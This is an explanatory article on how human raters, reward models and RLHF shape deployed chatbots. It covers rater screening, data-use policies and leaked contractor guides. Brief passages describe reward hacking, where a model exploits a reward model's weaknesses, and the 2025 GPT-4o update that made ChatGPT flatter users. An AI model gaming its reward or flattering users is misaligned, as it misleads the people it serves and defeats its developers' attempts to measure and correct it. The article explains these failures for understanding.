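# Human supervision of fine-tuning and feedback in deployed AI systems: who rates outputs and how

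## How human ratings change a deployed language model

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, which teaches it to continue documents well but not to reliably answer questions or follow instructions. A second stage, known as fine-tuning or post-training, turns it into a chatbot or a coding assistant. This stage relies heavily on people who read and judge the model's answers. The judging continues after the product is released. The developer's employees, paid workers at outside firms, subject experts and ordinary users all contribute, and the developer uses their judgments to build the next version.

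The best-known way to change a language model using human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) defines it as three combined processes: collecting people's evaluations of a model's outputs, training a second model to imitate those evaluations, and then training the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. Researchers originally developed the technique for simulated robots and Atari games. It is attractive for language models because most people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one, and nobody knows how to define a good answer with a formula.

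A rater is anyone whose judgement of a model's output the developer records for training or testing. A small number of raters can influence what a very large number of users read. Mistakes reach just as many users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges one such mistake, an April 2025 update to GPT‑4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company withdrew the update within days.

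### From a click to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is still the clearest public description of the whole sequence. It explains how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a family of models that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers for the model to imitate. The training set held about 13,000 prompts (the texts the model responds to), with answers written by contractors, who are raters paid through an outside firm rather than employed by the developer.

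Suppose a user asks a language model for a polite letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The model chooses its words partly at random, so it can produce several letters from the same request. A rater sees two of them. Letter A is short and asks for a repair date, while letter B is longer and threatens legal action. The rater chooses A. This is a preference comparison, a judgement that one of two or more answers to the same prompt is better. The useful record consists of the prompt, both letters and the rater's choice.

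Ouyang and colleagues gathered such comparisons by asking contractors to rank four to nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36. Their dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, that when a rater compares answers, the chosen one only has to be better than the alternatives on the screen. A rater might choose between two letters that both misstate a tenant's rights, and the data would still record a win for one of them.

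People could never read all the answers that a model produces during the rest of its training. The developer therefore trains a reward model, a separate model that predicts how highly raters would rate a new answer. It usually starts life as a language model, with its last layer replaced so that it puts out a single number, the reward, instead of words. The link between these numbers and the raters' clicks is the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of choice between two items:

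P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for the two answers, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. If letter A has a reward of 1.2 and letter B a reward of 0.2, the difference is 1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that raters would choose letter A, the short one, about 73 times out of 100. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5.

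Only the difference between two rewards matters, as Lambert stresses. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73, so a reward of 1.2 is neither good nor bad on its own. Ouyang and colleagues set a reference point by shifting the scale so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded clicks. For each comparison, the misfit is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater chose. In the boiler example, the misfit is about 0.31 if the rater chose A, as predicted, and about 1.31 if the rater chose B. An unexpected click therefore changes the model more than an expected one. The same parameters must fit thousands of comparisons, so no single click determines the scores. Where raters split evenly between two answers, the best available fit is to score both the same.

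A figure of 0.73 could mean that each rater wavers and picks A about three times in four, or that roughly three quarters of raters firmly want the short letter and the rest firmly want the long one. The formula simplifies by treating the two situations alike. Later stages of training then use a single score, which reflects the minority's view only as a smaller gap between the two letters.

Reward models are far from perfect at predicting raters' choices. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of raters in the fifth group 69.6% of the time.

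### From a score to a changed model

The developer then uses the reward model for reinforcement learning, training that makes a model more likely to give answers that score highly on a reward. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the language model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. The process repeats with another prompt. The rater who preferred the short letter to the landlord never sees these answers, although that preference helps determine their scores. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 customer prompts and no human labels.

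This arrangement can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A reward model only approximates the raters' preferences, and it is least reliable on text unlike anything they saw. Training only for the highest score would tend to push the language model toward producing such text. According to Lambert, the results can include repeated text, sudden changes of language, excessive special characters, or mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer.

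The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting away from the old model. During training, software compares how probable each answer is under the new weights with how probable it was under the old ones, and subtracts something from the reward when the new model has become much keener on that answer. In symbols:

adjusted reward = r − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the old model)

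The number β sets how strict the penalty is. In an illustrative case, β is 0.1 and an answer has a reward of 1.2. If the new model is four times as likely as the old one to write that answer, the penalty is about 0.14, which leaves most of the reward. If it is a thousand times as likely, the penalty is about 0.69, which removes more than half. The new model can still change, but a large change is worthwhile only if the reward is also large. The average of this log ratio over the new model's answers is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. By Lambert's account, most RLHF systems still used some version of the penalty as of 2026.

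The penalty limits how far the new model moves from the old one, but it doesn't measure whether the change is an improvement. Strengthening a bad habit that the old model already showed occasionally adds little to the penalty, because the old model didn't assign such answers a low probability.

Raters preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT‑3, the model from which OpenAI had started, about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original with 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data favoured the new models at about the same rate. The training lowered scores on some public language tests, but the team recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back in. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their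 contractors and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly.

Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the newest model's answers. Lambert explains that old comparisons become less useful because each model has its own writing patterns, so judgements about a model closely related to the one in training are a better guide than judgements about a different one.

Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. According to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), it is much easier to run and has become a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation can instead use single marks of approval or disapproval. This suits a thumbs-up button, where the user sees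 one answer rather than a pair.

### Testing and release

Training for a product in daily use can combine human ratings with other signals. OpenAI's 2025 account of how it updates ChatGPT describes supervised fine-tuning on ideal answers, some from people and some from existing models, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards from a variety of sources. OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal shapes the final behaviour, so a preference for short letters may have little effect if another signal favours thoroughness.

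Teams test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one candidate checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights that the developer can test, release or restore. The candidate goes through automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff also chat with it at length, in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and other tests check for dangerous behaviour. If the results are good enough, the company runs an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to the current or the changed model. The company uses human reactions again at this stage, this time to help decide whether to proceed to general release. Between May 2024 and early May 2025, OpenAI shipped five major updates of this kind to GPT‑4o.

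### What else changes a chatbot's behaviour

A chatbot may start to answer a user differently for any of four reasons, only one of which involves training.

- The text of the current conversation. The user types "no bullet points, please", and the request stays among the text that the model reads before each reply. It normally has no effect on a new conversation.
- Stored user memory. Some products save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. The chatbot may then avoid bullet points for this user next week, and for nobody else.
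- The system prompt. These are the operator's standing instructions, which the model reads before the conversation starts. One added line about bullet points can affect every user of the product within hours, and the operator can delete it as quickly.
- The weights. If raters consistently prefer answers in plain paragraphs, a later version of the model may write that way by default, for everyone, with no instruction at all.

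In the first three cases, the model itself is unchanged and only its input text differs. This matters when tracing a fault, because removing a sentence from a system prompt is much less work than retraining or replacing a model.

Most chatbots' weights stay fixed between updates, so correcting a chatbot does not immediately change how it answers other users. A conversation can alter the weights only if the developer later includes it in training data, which may depend on the product and the user's settings. Under the March 2026 version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individual ChatGPT users' conversations unless they opt out. By default, it does not train on data from business customers or from programmers who connect to its models directly, unless they opt in. Temporary Chats are not used for training, and they neither use nor create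 memories.

In the help-centre version of the same article, OpenAI adds that when a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it may use the entire conversation for training, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar practice for its chatbot, Claude. When a user gives feedback, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, detaches it from the user's ID before using it, and may train on it.

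### Whose judgements go in

Five sources of judgement recur in developers' accounts.

Employees set the targets and try out candidate models before release. Contractors have done much of the routine comparison of outputs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 of them through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Subject experts judge work that a layperson cannot check. They are so scarce that, according to Lambert, buyers of mathematics or coding data must reserve their time weeks ahead.

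Users are the most numerous source of feedback and the least controlled. They have no instructions to follow, and they judge answers to their own questions, so they know what they wanted, while a contractor reading the prompt afterwards has to guess. Their feedback can be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is a reaction the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a written complaint. Implicit feedback is a judgement the developer infers from what the user does next, such as rephrasing the question, leaving, or keeping an edit that a coding assistant proposed. Implicit feedback is plentiful because it takes no extra effort from the user, but it is hard to interpret. Somebody who leaves after one answer may have found what they needed or may have given up. OpenAI uses both kinds in its A/B tests, where it looks at thumbs, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Some companies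 use side-by-side comparisons only to find out which model people prefer, so not all of these choices are used in training.

AI graders apply rules written by people. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of written principles, and the criticisms become training material. This reduces the amount of human rating and shifts human influence to whoever drafts the principles. Developers also combine approaches. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes starting from the principles in the Model Spec, then using signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down to teach models how to apply them.

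Developers mostly keep secret how much each source contributes to a given product. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

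## What developers publish about choosing and instructing raters

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each published a long technical paper on how they had trained a chatbot. These papers are among the fullest public accounts of who rates a chatbot's answers. The models are obsolete, but the papers include pass marks, agreement rates and excerpts from the raters' instructions.

### OpenAI's screening tests, 2022

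Ouyang and colleagues picked the roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors from a larger pool of candidates, using four criteria.

- Flagging sensitive text. Candidates marked prompts and answers that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political material. The researchers had marked the same texts and calculated the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement.
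- Ranking answers. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared the results with their own rankings.
- Writing. Candidates answered delicate prompts, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
- Coverage. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that covered many groups between them, but said it could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

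The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the flagging and ranking tasks and an average writing score of 6 out of 7. They treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively.

Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. About three quarters of respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points in these figures.

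The instructions for InstructGPT's contractors called for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, but the order of priority changed during the project. While producing training data, contractors put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers said they really cared about these. Ouyang and colleagues explained that training the model to refuse harmful requests would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later.

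For the final evaluations, raters were instructed to normally prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. They could choose the more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside high-stakes fields such as loans, therapy, and medical or legal advice. For example, if one letter to the landlord about the broken boiler is much more thorough but gets a legal deadline slightly wrong, a rater who regards the letter as legal advice should choose the plainer, accurate one. In borderline cases, raters were instructed to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

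Instructions to raters can affect a model in ways their writers did not intend. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions that had fairly clear answers. Its output for a question about what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed was that nobody could predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain facts, but they did not test this explanation by changing the instruction.

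### Anthropic's lighter checks, 2022

Anthropic largely let its raters decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The first recruits were US-based workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who held its "Masters" qualification. They chatted with a model about anything they liked, and at each turn they chose the more helpful and honest of two possible replies.

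About 20 people produced roughly 80% of Anthropic's early data. Anthropic's researchers read samples of their conversations and kept the workers whose writing was varied and sophisticated, assuming that people who wrote well would also judge well. They did not consider whether the workers agreed with them. The preferred group eventually had around 30 people, about half of them from Upwork. Anthropic stayed in daily contact with the group and tried to pay all its workers significantly above California's minimum wage.

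The researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 pairs of replies. The two groups agreed about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor. Choosing at random would have produced about 50% agreement.

The instructions required workers to check facts and never reward the model for making things up. In one worked example, a user asks for the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. A reply that quotes $317 is "a terrible response", because the model had no access to fares. Even so, workers often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have caught by clicking. Published instructions are therefore weak evidence of how raters judged replies.

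For a separate dataset, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful of two replies. The conversation continued from that reply, so it tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues concluded that this method had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have users choose the better reply.

They also tried standard checks on raters' work, such as having raters review one another's conversations, but agreement was a poor guide to quality. Raters who raised difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores, because it is harder to choose between two sophisticated replies than between two simple ones. A developer that dismissed the raters with the lowest agreement scores could lose the people who tested the model hardest.

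### Meta's graded comparisons, 2023

Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for the chat version of its Llama 2 model. *Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests for prospective raters. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and answer writing, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. The third compared candidates' preferences on 31 questions with those of members of Meta's team, and candidates passed if they matched on more than 26. In the last test, candidates had to write at least six answers, which Meta's staff marked by hand.

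Raters who passed wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model and chose one. They then graded the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta used these grades to adjust the training of the reward model:

misfit = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin m is larger when the rater saw a bigger difference. In the boiler example, the rewards for the two letters differed by 1, which gave a misfit of about 0.31 when the rater chose letter A. With an illustrative margin of 1, the misfit would rise to about 0.69, so training would push the two rewards further apart.

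Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted raters' choices in 80.7% of pairs where they had graded one response significantly better, but in only 54.7% of pairs where they had graded it negligibly better or were unsure. Raters also agreed with one another less often when the two responses were close.

Meta collected new comparisons in weekly batches so that the reward model could keep up with changes in the chatbot's writing. It collected judgements of helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines for each. It excluded from the reward model's training data any safety comparison in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it assumed that people would prefer the safer answer.

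Contractors had also written example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Experienced content managers reviewed these and could correct small errors or send an answer back with comments. Meta found that training on answers from different vendors produced markedly different models. Staff examined 180 examples and found that the model's own answers were often as good as the contractors', so Meta stopped at 27,540 examples and moved more of its budget to comparisons.

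For Llama 3, Meta kept a similar process and repeated the training cycle six times. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that some comparisons included a third, edited answer, ranked above the one the rater first chose. Editing lets a rater who dislikes both answers correct the better one, which a simple comparison does not allow.

### Written standards for people and machines

The contractors' instructions were the closest thing InstructGPT had to a written code of behaviour. Since 2024, OpenAI has published a much more detailed one, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a target that the company trains its models toward and tests them against. Hard rules, such as the ban on helping to build a bomb, apply whatever a user or business customer wants, while defaults, such as tone, apply until someone asks for something else. The Spec also gives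 short examples of good and bad answers. In one, a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should receive it without first having to justify the business ethically.

A developer's standard can determine which answer is better before a rater's own taste matters. In one of Meta's 2023 training examples, a user asks for a brutal roast with swearing, and the answer a contractor wrote refuses and suggests constructive feedback instead. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that its models should generally go along with a request to be roasted. A grader who followed Meta's example would reward the refusal, while one who followed OpenAI's rule would usually mark it down.

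A written standard is also easier to revise than a dataset. OpenAI instructed InstructGPT's raters that an answer should correct a false premise, but the model sometimes accepted one, which the researchers attributed to too few such cases in the training data. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour it expects from its models now or within three months, but acknowledges that training may lag behind.

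The same text can guide both people and software. Apart from its overview, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists of direct instructions to the model, although OpenAI's 2026 article describes humans as the document's primary audience. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained reward models on human and AI judgements, the team gave the AI judges the human raters' guidelines almost unchanged. It removed passages about using language models and, for judges without web access, passages about searching the web, then added up to eight worked comparisons. The written principles in Constitutional AI, which Anthropic calls a constitution, have a similar function.

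Sharing a guide in this way should make grading more uniform, but a badly worded rule can then mislead every grader, so the drafting is important. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Model Spec, and dozens of employees have written parts of it. A broad group from several departments approves the final updates, and the company also uses public feedback. Contractors in 2022 could ask a researcher about awkward cases in a shared chat room, but an AI grader has only the text, so the drafters have to anticipate more of them.

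### Physicians who write the marking scheme

A general code of behaviour does not equip a layperson to judge whether an answer about chest pain is medically sound. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped OpenAI develop HealthBench, a test of 5,000 realistic health conversations.

The physicians wrote rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer. Suppose a user describes chest pain spreading to one arm. A rubric might award points for telling the user to call an ambulance and for asking about other symptoms, and deduct points for suggesting a wait until morning. Once a physician has set the criteria, another person or an AI grader can apply them to answers from any number of models, so a few hours of a scarce expert's time can support much more grading.

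A rubric also records more than a preference comparison does. If a physician only marks answer A as better, the developer has to guess why, whereas a rubric can show that the model gave the right advice about the ambulance but asked no questions. HealthBench divides its results into seven themes and five aspects of performance for a similar purpose. The survey reports that leading models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. Those results are for 2025 models, but the gap between average and worst-case scores is still a good reason not to rely on the average alone.

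A grader using a rubric may ignore a serious error if no criterion covers it. The panel also averages only about four physicians per country. HealthBench measures how far a model meets these physicians' criteria, but it does not establish how much medical expertise went into the model's training.

### Which users' chats and ratings may go into training

Ordinary users contribute data under the developer's privacy terms. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers who tried early models on OpenAI's Playground web page. OpenAI repeatedly notified these customers that it might train on their data. The team used at most 200 prompts per user, removed personal information from the training prompts, and left out data from customers' live products.

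Current policies distinguish between individual and business accounts, and between ordinary conversations and those that a user rates.

| Account | Ordinary conversations | After the user sends feedback |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, individual | OpenAI may train on them unless the user opts out | OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even after an opt-out |
| OpenAI, business or API | OpenAI does not train on them by default | In the Playground, if the organisation has enabled feedback, a user can share the conversation so far, including uploaded files |
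| Claude, individual | Anthropic may train on them if the user allows it | Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Claude, business or API | Anthropic does not train on them by default | Anthropic may train on the user's chats and coding sessions |

The API is the connection through which programmers use a company's models in their own software.

Opting out of training on ChatGPT conversations applies only to new conversations. OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ* explains that opting out does not delete any chats, so a user who wants a chat removed must delete it separately. A parent may control the setting on a linked teenager's account, and an employer may control it in a company workspace. Business customers can also choose to share data from testing or fine-tuning models on OpenAI's platform, but this sharing is off by default.

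Anthropic changed its terms for individual users in August 2025. Under *Updates to our consumer terms*, it keeps data for five years from users who allow training and for 30 days from those who do not, except for any feedback they send. Anthropic does not use conversations that users delete in future training. It also excludes Incognito chats from model improvement, even if the user has otherwise allowed it.

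A user who rates one answer may therefore share more than they realise. Suppose a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training spends an hour discussing a diagnosis, then presses thumbs-down to report an error in one answer. OpenAI may then train on the whole conversation. The company has a practical reason for wanting the earlier messages, because a complaint about one answer may make little sense without them.

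Under these defaults, business customers contribute little unless they choose to, so the available conversations probably over-represent individual users. Conversations from people who have opted out can still be included when they send feedback, which they may do mostly when something has gone wrong.

### The case for a small, trained pool

OpenAI and Meta both selected raters partly for agreeing with their own staff, while Anthropic did not. The argument for selecting raters is mainly practical. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small so that researchers could communicate closely with people who were working on the task full-time. The researchers could then answer questions and correct confusing instructions. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, noisy feedback can significantly harm the final model, and unclear instructions can introduce systematic bias. A small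 group is also easier to hold accountable, because a developer can trace a strange pattern in the data to particular raters and ask them about it.

The objection is that agreement doesn't always show competence. A candidate who agrees with a careful researcher about whether a summary contradicts its source article is probably competent, but agreement about whether a political joke is offensive may show only that the two people share an outlook. OpenAI's and Meta's tests included both sorts of question, so a good score could reflect either competence or a similar outlook. Meta's third test scored candidates against the staff's own preferences.

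Developers also train raters after hiring them. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a critical essay on InstructGPT, points out that OpenAI's description of coaching its contractors could almost describe how it trained the model, since both received instructions and corrections until they produced what the researchers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues largely concede this, noting that they wrote the instructions and settled the difficult cases themselves.

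Hiring raters from more countries may not be enough to broaden a model's outlook. Most of the InstructGPT contractors who answered the survey were not American, yet they applied rules written at an American company. *RLHF Deciphered* cites research that found deployed models tend to reflect Western views. Raters' instructions are only one possible cause, since the text that models are first trained on may well have the same slant.

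For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened contractors. Screening therefore did not produce a visibly more consistent team, although the study was not designed to compare the groups on this. The unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT‑3 to a similar degree, which is some evidence that the model had not simply learned the quirks of the screened team. But the improvement over GPT‑3 was so large that raters with quite different views on religion or politics could all have noticed it.

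Bai and colleagues trained a successful assistant without selecting workers for agreement. This evidence supports close contact with a stable group of raters more strongly than it supports choosing people who already agree with the researchers. Agreement tests are easiest to defend on questions with a checkable answer. On contested questions, asking several people and recording where they differ would be more informative. To save money, OpenAI usually asked only one contractor to judge each set of answers, so it had little chance of discovering such differences. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that when a text particularly affects a minority group, the preferences of that group's members might deserve extra weight.

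### What the documents leave out

Even the detailed early papers have gaps. Meta's appendix on its raters gives the pass marks for each test, but not how many people passed, where they lived or what they earned. OpenAI's appendix reports that 17 of the 19 contractors who answered a satisfaction survey thought their pay was fair, but does not give the rate. Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons, so outsiders can at least examine the choices its workers made.

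OpenAI's Model Spec leaves out training methods so that the company can change them without rewriting its goals. It includes guidance that a model should avoid flattery, but no record of how many people or AI graders checked for flattery in a particular update, or what OpenAI did when they disagreed.

Privacy policies describe what a company may do with a rated conversation, which leaves many outcomes possible. A thumbs-down might enter the training data for a reward model, lead an employee to investigate a bug, or have no effect. The policies don't give the share of ratings used in training or explain how the company filters out careless and malicious ones.

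## What leaked guides, reporting and worker surveys show about rating work

Developers rarely publish the instructions their current raters follow, but journalists have obtained some from contractors, and a union has surveyed data workers about how they do the job. These sources are newer than the technical papers of 2022 and 2023 and show more of the daily work. However, most of the workers who contributed are anonymous, and outsiders cannot tell how typical they are.

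### A rating task at OpenAI

Project Lily is OpenAI's internal name for a programme in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate alternative replies. Cox (2026) described it in *Inside 'Project Lily'* for the technology news site 404 Media. He had seen instruction guides, Slack channels, real prompts and the rating system, and had spoken to someone who works on the prompts. Several other outlets retold the story, some with useful details, but they all depend on the same leak, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

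A contractor chooses a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. The contractor summarises what the user wanted, then rates and criticises a set of ChatGPT's answers. According to Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, the summary is one sentence long and there are four answers. The contractor must identify at least three points that match or depart from the behaviour OpenAI expects. The contractor scores each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve).

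Summarizing the user's request before scoring probably helps contractors keep it in mind. A rater who has written "the user wants the landlord to repair the boiler" is less likely to reward an elegant essay on tenancy law. If the summary is wrong, a checker can also see why the scores are odd.

OpenAI's guide calls for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors mark down flattery and any suggestion that the chatbot is a person. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that ChatGPT may write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports that OpenAI also wants fewer emojis, less "AI-speak" and more restrained, professional language.

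Suppose the user with the broken boiler asks what to write to the landlord, and ChatGPT produces four answers. The first praises the user's patience. The second opens with "I know how miserable a cold flat is". The third is plain and polite, but states without a source that the landlord has 24 hours to act. The fourth is just as plain and only asks for a repair date. Under the reported rules, the first should lose marks for flattery and the second for claiming human experience. The third is harder to score, because Punto Informatico reports that contractors look more closely at medical, legal and financial answers that lack sources, while Tom's Hardware reports that they do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes.

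A high score from this project is therefore better evidence that an answer is pleasant and relevant than that it is true. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team evaluates accuracy. If OpenAI weighted the Lily scores too heavily relative to such a team's judgements, it could train a chatbot that sounds calm and professional but gives wrong answers.

One contractor complained that the guidelines change frequently and sometimes contradict each other. Some revision is unavoidable, because correcting a chatbot's flattery may make it cold. But if raters gave an affectionate answer a 6 under last month's guide and a 3 under this month's, a reward model trained on both scores would learn a compromise that neither guide intended. The developer can avoid this by recording which version of the guide each rater used and discarding or re-rating old answers. The leaked material doesn't show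 whether OpenAI does this.

The leak also doesn't show how OpenAI uses the scores. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language account of the leak, notes that the material does not identify the model OpenAI is training. OpenAI could turn the scores into preference comparisons for training, or use them only to test a finished model. The leak documents contractors' work well, but it is weak evidence of how much that work changes ChatGPT.

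### What raters learn about users

Contractors on Project Lily do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a "user memories summary" above the prompt. The summary describes what the person has used ChatGPT for and may indicate where they live. Cox saw prompts in which users asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private.

OpenAI told 404 Media that it first runs conversations through a version of Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. The company acknowledges on its web page about the model that it can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references. It can also remove too much or too little when there is little context, especially in short texts. Contractors serve as a second filter because they must escalate any personal information they find, but by then they have already read it.

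Removing more information could make some ratings worse. If a user asks for a weekend walk near home and the filter deletes the town, the rater can't tell whether the suggested walk is nearby. The memory summary presumably exists for a similar reason, since a rater needs to know something about the user to judge whether a personalised answer suits that user.

According to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*, four Meta contractors hired by the training companies Outlier and Alignerr told Business Insider that they repeatedly saw names, phone numbers and email addresses in chats with Meta's chatbot. Users had typed some of these details, and Meta had placed others beside the chat. One contractor reported finding personal information in more than half of the thousands of chats they reviewed each week. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it deliberately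 limits what contractors see, but that those working on personalisation may access certain personal information under its published policies.

OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it told users that people might read their chats. After publication, it pointed to a help page stating that humans may review content to "improve model performance". Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old, but the person who worked on the prompts doubted that users knew about the practice. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, so hiding usernames from contractors would not remove that duty.

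Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve Claude. It told 404 Media that the review covers users who have switched on the "Help improve our AI models" setting, and that it removes account identifiers first. Punto Informatico says the review covers everyone who has not switched the setting off. Most of the other accounts match what Anthropic told 404 Media, and the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with details that appear in only one account.

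### Recruiters, pay and scale

OpenAI finds some of the Lily contractors through a recruitment firm, Crossing Hurdles, and they receive their pay through Mercor, a company that supplies workers for AI training. One of the hundreds of contractors, based in North America, reported earning more than $50 an hour, though others may earn different amounts. Tom's Hardware quotes a reviewer as calling the work "very rote".

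Specialists can earn more. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer advanced questions. Each question took an average of about two hours, so an answer cost around $200 in wages. One question was how to measure the effect of human DNA variants on gene activity, and how best to test thousands of variants for under $50,000. OpenAI used the answers to help its models handle similar questions from customers. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both put more effort into having experts teach their models.

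Recruiters for the genetics questions need evidence of expertise, such as a doctorate. Candidates for Project Lily mainly need to read carefully, recognise condescension and apply a long guide consistently, and a doctorate in genetics doesn't guarantee any of these skills.

One internal OpenAI document that 404 Media saw refers to projects with more than 10,000 contractors. That is about 250 times the size of the InstructGPT team, whose members could consult researchers directly. On the newer projects, contractors post questions to each other on Slack, and some contractors review the others' work. A misunderstanding can therefore spread widely before an OpenAI researcher hears about it.

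### Raters who hand the work to a chatbot

*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published eight days after the first investigation, reported on contractors who had used AI to do their rating work. Cox interviewed three people on various OpenAI projects. Two said that others had lost their places for using AI, and one called it "the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". A contractor who admitted using AI shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

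Mercor, which employed two of the people interviewed, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes any expert it confirms has done so. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the article, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

The ban is consistent with developers' own use of AI graders. A developer that chooses to use an AI grader knows which model produced each judgement and can compare it with human ones. When a contractor secretly pastes four answers into a chatbot and copies its scores, the developer records them as human judgement. If the chatbot favours flattering answers, the project could teach ChatGPT the flattery it was meant to remove. Using AI to correct the grammar of a criticism is less serious if the rater chose the score, but a checker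 who sees only the finished text can't easily tell whether the rater did.

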